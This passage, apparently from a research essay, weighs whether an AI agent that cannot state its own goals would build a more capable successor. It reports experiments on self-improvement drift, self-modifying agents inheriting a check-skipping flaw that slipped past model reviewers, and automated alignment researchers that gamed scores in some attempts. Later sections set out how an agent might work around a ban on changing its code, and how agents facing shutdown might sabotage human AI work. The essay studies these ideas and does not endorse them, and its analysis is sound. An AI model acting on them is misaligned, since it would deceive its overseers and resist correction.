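Experiments on repeated self-improvement are recent and fairly small. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model revise its answers to 189 programming, mathematics and truthful question-answering tasks, for up to 20 cycles each. They measured drift by comparing each answer with the model's first, giving most weight to changes in meaning. They stopped a task if drift passed 0.44, and whenever an answer broke a written rule, they noted this in the next cycle's instructions.

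Quality rose by 18.3 per cent in programming, 16.8 per cent in mathematics and 3.8 per cent in truthfulness, while average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. The model broke no rules in programming or mathematics. On the 63 truthfulness tasks it broke them 170 times, and in more than half of these cases it made something up.

Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same cycles without safeguards, so the experiment can't show that the safeguards kept drift low. They also report in one place that 27.5 per cent of tasks converged and in another that 91.5 per cent did. A more basic problem is that they measured changes in answers, which can happen without a change in goals, as when a model corrects a mistake. They acknowledge that their method needs explicit rules, which are hard to write for many ethical properties.

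*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) is more informative about successors because the systems it studied actually rewrote themselves. Three self-modifying coding agents evolved for between 4 and 12 generations on tests they could pass only by skipping certificate checks. In each system, with at least one language model, skipping the check became a general habit that later versions inherited. The affected agents skipped it in all 30 of their solutions to ordinary tasks that gave no reason to do so. Agents that evolved on clean tests never skipped it.

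Roesner and Kohno then took one affected agent from each of the three systems and let it evolve for another four to ten generations. After clean tests, 28 to 30 of each agent's 30 solutions still had the flaw. After general security tests, 27 to 30 did. Tests written specifically to penalise the flaw reduced the counts to 8, 0 and 0, but only one of the three agents had completely removed the source of the problem.

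The clean tests did not catch the flaw because a program that skips the check still works. The flaw resembled the bugs that Christiano expects designers to avoid, since the agents still behaved almost as intended. But the researchers had set out to produce it, and the agents had no motive to hide it. Review did not reliably catch it either. In one system, a committee of three language-model reviewers let the change through. When the researchers added a reviewer told to veto security problems, it approved the change in the first generation and objected in the next.

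Roesner and Kohno ran each set-up only once or twice, and the underlying models never changed. In one of the three systems, the flaw spread only after they altered the instructions for self-improvement. The original instructions favored general improvements over fixes for particular tasks, which seems to have protected the system by accident. Even so, the results are discouraging for an agent with an unstated goal. Only tests aimed at the flaw did much to remove it, and an agent would already have to know what it had left out to write such a test.

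Pu and colleagues point out that showing a change is an improvement does not show that later versions inherit the benefit. Yet another experiment is needed to show that a revised method of improvement produces better changes than the old method would have. Their survey found that, where systems revise and reuse their methods, researchers have studied gains in capability more directly than whether constraints survive and people can still intervene. It also cites a related survey that found only limited evidence of successful repair across successors. This literature does not yet provide a figure such as 99 per cent per handover.

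### Handing the work to automated researchers

Christiano's suggestion that AI systems could take over the problem has had a partial trial. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to build agents that try to correct misbehaviour in other models. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. (The version on Anthropic's blog has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.)

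For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and saw the resulting model's scores on three to five sets of tests, but not the questions. The researchers used another set, which the agents knew nothing about, to measure whether the improvement carried over. They disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

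For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the original model on the hidden tests. Methods that the researchers selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method and together covered seven of the failures. On average, the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

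One trial more closely resembled a predecessor shaping its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only around 2,400 examples and brought the model's score on an audit of all ten failures to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers.

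These results support the idea that AI systems can do much of the work of making other systems reliable. The hidden tests are especially encouraging because they show that progress on several narrow measures can extend to one that nobody optimised. Optimising a single measure didn't have this effect. By testing its successor in many different ways, the archive agent might similarly protect some things it forgot to mention.

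But the researchers had named every failure that the hidden tests measured. A successor could be honest, discreet and free of flattery while openly discarding every original letter. Chen and colleagues recognise that unknown and rare failures are a problem for their method, since the agents need a test to improve against. They propose training a forecaster on past models' failures to predict the next model's, and turning a few examples of a new failure into a test. The archive agent could write such a test after finding the first empty shelf, but the letters from that shelf would already be gone. Anthropic also cautions that the study didn't check whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks, and a successor that keeps improving might well undergo such training.

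Monitors found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They also cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated research is more dangerous when people find the results hard to judge, because they may miss the researcher's errors. Checking whether a successor has kept an unstated goal is a task of this kind. The archive agent would have to assess the automated researcher's answer with the same appraiser that approved the plain-text archive.

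## Whether such an agent would choose to improve itself

The archive agent can't prove that a more capable successor would keep its goal, and it could trust a successor wrongly without knowing it. It could therefore decline to build one. Most theorists of artificial agents have expected agents to improve themselves, since nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more ability. They also hold that nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to keep that goal unchanged. An agent that can't fully state what it wants may be unable to act on both reasons.

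### Two motives with one source

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines drives as tendencies that will appear in sufficiently advanced systems unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He argues that goal-seeking systems will try to improve themselves, and that self-improving systems will then try to clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and protect those functions from change. His example in *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a chess robot that resists being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

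If agents have a drive to clarify their goals, an agent that can't state its goal will at least try to. It may not succeed, because its past behaviour fits many different goals and its preferences may be circular.

Omohundro also doubted that anyone could prevent self-improvement. In the talk *agi 08 talk the basic ai drives* (2009), he imagined a system that feels nauseous whenever it changes its source code. It would try to get around the nausea, perhaps by building proxy agents to do the forbidden computations, or by adding a layer of software that it could edit without touching the code underneath. He called trying to stop such systems "a hopeless task". But both workarounds create something new, and the system would have to ask whether its proxies shared its goal.

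Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include cognitive enhancement and goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged. He thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself has little reason to care about any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue the goal.

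Bostrom allows exceptions to both aims, gaining intelligence and preserving goals. An agent with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence of its own, and a sea squirt larva digests part of its brain once it has attached itself to a suitable rock. An agent might also deliberately adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trust it, or drop part of a utility function that takes a lot of resources to store and will probably never matter. Omohundro's exceptions include systems under duress, such as a defeated military system that accepts a modified goal to avoid destruction.

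A footnote in Bostrom comes closest to the archive agent's position. He suggests that an agent that has no serious rivals but isn't certain it will remain stable might refrain from developing technologies that could threaten its stability.

An agent's aim of improving itself conflicts with its aim of preserving its goal because both depend on that goal. The agent wants more ability so that it can better achieve the goal, and a more able successor helps only if it still has the goal. An agent that can't verify that its successor will keep the goal has to treat self-improvement as a gamble.

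### The gamble in numbers

Let p be the chance that the goal survives, G the gain if it does, and L the loss if it doesn't. The agent should improve itself if

p × G > (1 − p) × L,

which is the same as p > L / (G + L).

If the archive agent values carrying on as it is at 90, a faithful successor at 100 and an unfaithful one at 0, then G is 10 and L is 90. It would then choose to improve itself only if p is above 90 per cent. Other values give very different thresholds.

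| Agent's situation | Carrying on | Faithful successor | Unfaithful successor | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing well | 90 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Doing badly | 30 | 100 | 0 | 30% |
| Doing well, but an unfaithful successor would do active harm | 90 | 100 | −100 | 95% |
| Doing well, with an almost unlimited goal | 90 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.9% |

The last row is a special case in which Bostrom expects an agent to value enhancement very highly. The agent's goal has no natural limit, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. On these numbers it should enhance itself even if it is nearly certain to lose its goal, so doubt about whether a goal will survive doesn't make every agent cautious.

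The agent may also be able to wait. Suppose the ambitious agent puts p at 50 per cent today but expects to raise it to 95 per cent by studying its own goals for ten years. Improving now is worth 5,000 on average, and improving later is worth 9,500 minus whatever value is lost by waiting. The agent should wait unless it would lose more than about 47 per cent of the 9,500. Even an agent that would accept very poor odds has a reason to seek better ones first, if nothing threatens it in the meantime.

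The formula doesn't require a written goal, and Christiano would have the agent estimate p the way it estimates anything else. But an agent with poor self-knowledge may get p badly wrong. If it mistakes its stated objective for its true one, it will be too confident in any successor that satisfies the stated one.

### Salib's case for restraint

Salib argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. He takes the standard argument that a highly capable AI with the wrong goals would endanger people and applies it to an AI considering whether to create a more capable version of itself. The AI would have much the same difficulty passing on its goals as people do. In his example, an agent values bending metal but its successor values casting it. He says an AI would fear this outcome, but he means only that it would act as if it did. He knew of only one earlier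 academic paper that formally examined such incentives. That paper, by Joshua Gans, assumed among other things that the AI could not solve the alignment problem.

In his account, whether an agent chooses to improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three capabilities: improving itself, recognising the risk that an improved system would have conflicting goals, and aligning an improved system with itself.

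| Order in which the capabilities arrive | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Recognising risk, self-improvement, alignment | Holds back until it has solved alignment |
| Recognising risk, alignment, self-improvement | Holds back until it can improve safely |
| Self-improvement, recognising risk, alignment | Improves at first, stops when it sees the risk, and resumes after solving alignment |
| Self-improvement, alignment, recognising risk | Improves without a pause |
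| Alignment, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it is able to |

Salib thinks the order in the first row is by far the most likely, because he expects agents to solve easier problems before harder ones. To recognise the risk, an agent must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also know more about machine learning than anyone has yet discovered. Alignment looks harder still, because there seem to be many ways to build a capable system and few ways to build one that is also aligned. An agent looking for an aligned design would probably come across many that are only capable.

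He found the same order in the evidence from 2024. Most people could follow the argument about AI risk, only a few could advance the technology, and nobody had solved alignment. The language model GPT-4 could explain the danger that one AI might pose to another but didn't seem very good at machine learning research.

Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off when AI systems reached roughly human ability, at least if the systems could influence it. That would give people time to solve alignment first. He argued that most of the other orders would also be reassuring if they were likely. For example, if alignment were easier than self-improvement, people ought to be close to solving it, since they can already improve AI.

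Salib's table of capabilities treats alignment as either solved or unsolved, whereas the agent in the gamble needs only a high enough p. An agent with a modest goal might wait until it was nearly certain. An agent with an almost unlimited goal, the kind Salib most wants to see pause, could start much earlier, as soon as it seemed likely to lose more than it gained by waiting longer.

### Rivals and the threat of shutdown

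An agent that would prefer to wait may improve itself anyway because it expects another agent to do so. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Self-improvement races* argues that the changes that will probably work include all those certain to work, and many more. An agent that accepts some risk to its goals therefore has more changes to choose from and can improve faster. Part of the reason is Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, which shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as pursuing a certain goal. A careful agent could limit itself to changes it can prove safe, but it might lose to one that only tested its changes.

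A race between AI systems could be worse than one between countries. Human factions have fairly similar values, so each may prefer the other's victory to an AI that nobody controls. To the archive agent, a future run by a machine that cares only about paper clips may be no better than one run by its own failed successor, so it has less to lose by building a successor that might fail. Center on Long-Term Risk adds, however, that AI systems may be better than people at negotiating a compromise.

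Suppose two equally matched agents each have a 60 per cent chance of keeping their goal if they improve themselves now. If both wait, each can expect a payoff of 90. If only one improves, it takes control and expects 60, and the other gets nothing. If both improve, each has an even chance of winning and expects 30. This is a stag hunt, in which each agent does best to wait if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to wait, and to improve otherwise. If the payoff when both wait were only 50 each, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, because improving would be the better choice whatever the other did, although both would then expect 30 instead of 50.

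Salib thinks AI systems could solve such coordination problems more easily than people. The first system able to improve itself would have nobody to coordinate with, and the next few would form a small group. They might show one another their code, and exact copies could infer each other's plans from their own. Together they might stop people from building better systems by corrupting data, adding bugs or damaging hardware. They would have a second motive to do so, since developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

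Showing rivals their code would do little for agents that can't state their goals. A rival would find such a goal at least as hard to read as the agent itself does, and Salib acknowledges that making the relevant code comprehensible may be hard. The archive agent could sincerely promise to hold back but be unable to show that it would. Exact copies would do better, but systems from competing developers aren't copies of each other.

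An agent that may be replaced also has a reason to hurry. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the town will shut the archive agent down, and the agent expects nothing of value from whatever follows. Carrying on is then worth 27 to it instead of 90, and the p it needs to justify improving itself falls from 90 to 27 per cent. Any developer that regularly retires its models puts them in something like this position, so an AI with goals of its own might often expect to do worse by being cautious than by taking the risk.

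### Safer changes and unnoticed risks

An agent may avoid most of the gamble by choosing improvements that leave its goals alone. The archive agent could buy a better scanner or find a quicker way to search its catalogue. A small gain of 2 against a possible loss of 90 requires p to be above about 98 per cent, but a faster search might well meet that standard. Salib's worries about rival copies and much faster minds apply less to such small changes. He adds that better hardware might require an agent to build a semiconductor factory, which would give people more chances to notice and stop it. That would make the plan harder to carry out, but the agent could still want to do it, and it would not need a factory if it could rent extra processors. Salib's case is stronger against large changes to how an agent thinks than against self-improvement in general.

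Another agent might improve itself without noticing the risk. Salib argues that deliberate improvement takes more understanding than noticing the risk, and that accidental improvement is much less reliable than research. An agent that noticed the risk late would stop improving itself late, as in the third row of his table. He sets aside the possibility that people might improve AI with narrow tools that have no awareness of goals, which he considers a serious but separate danger.

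His reply depends on the agent applying the argument to itself. GPT-4 could explain the risk, but a system that can explain an argument won't necessarily act on it, and the early Qwen3 model's reports about its goals predicted its choices poorly. An agent could also accept the argument but misjudge its own case. If the archive agent believes that its goal is to preserve records of historical importance, it may conclude that this goal is easy to pass on, without considering how its successor will treat borderline records such as a telephone directory.

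A successor that is faithful to its predecessor may still be bad for people. Salib accepts this, and thinks an AI would be very dangerous if it had solved alignment for itself but had goals that conflict with human interests, because it would have no further reason to hold back from improving itself. When an AI has harmful goals, its inability to pass them on gives people some protection. A reliable way to transfer learned goals would help people build systems they could trust, but a system with harmful goals could use the same method on its successor.

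### Who decides at present

Developers already use AI to build AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* says Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. It either leads or collaborates closely with people in over 90 per cent of the work, but it didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The figures come from Anthropic's own prototype index, which is based on internal messages and documents.

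Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing a later company filing, that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code that September. Engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing its work, and each version of Claude helps to build the next. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was much weaker at choosing goals. Anthropic describes that weakness as the gap between present systems and one that could design its own successor autonomously.

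The first two capabilities have so far appeared in the order Salib expected, since language models could explain the risk before they could do much AI research. The plateau he predicted has not appeared, although AI now matches skilled people at part of that research. The lack of a plateau is only weak evidence against him, because his prediction was about systems with some influence over whether they are improved, and he warned that people might improve them anyway.

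People at Anthropic still decide whether there will be another Claude. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 worked persistently on training data for a more capable model, but the researchers had assigned the task, so its persistence is weak evidence about whether it would have chosen to train a successor. A better test would let a system decline the work without penalty and vary how likely the new model was to share its goals. If the system's willingness didn't change with that likelihood, the system would probably not be making the calculation that Salib describes.
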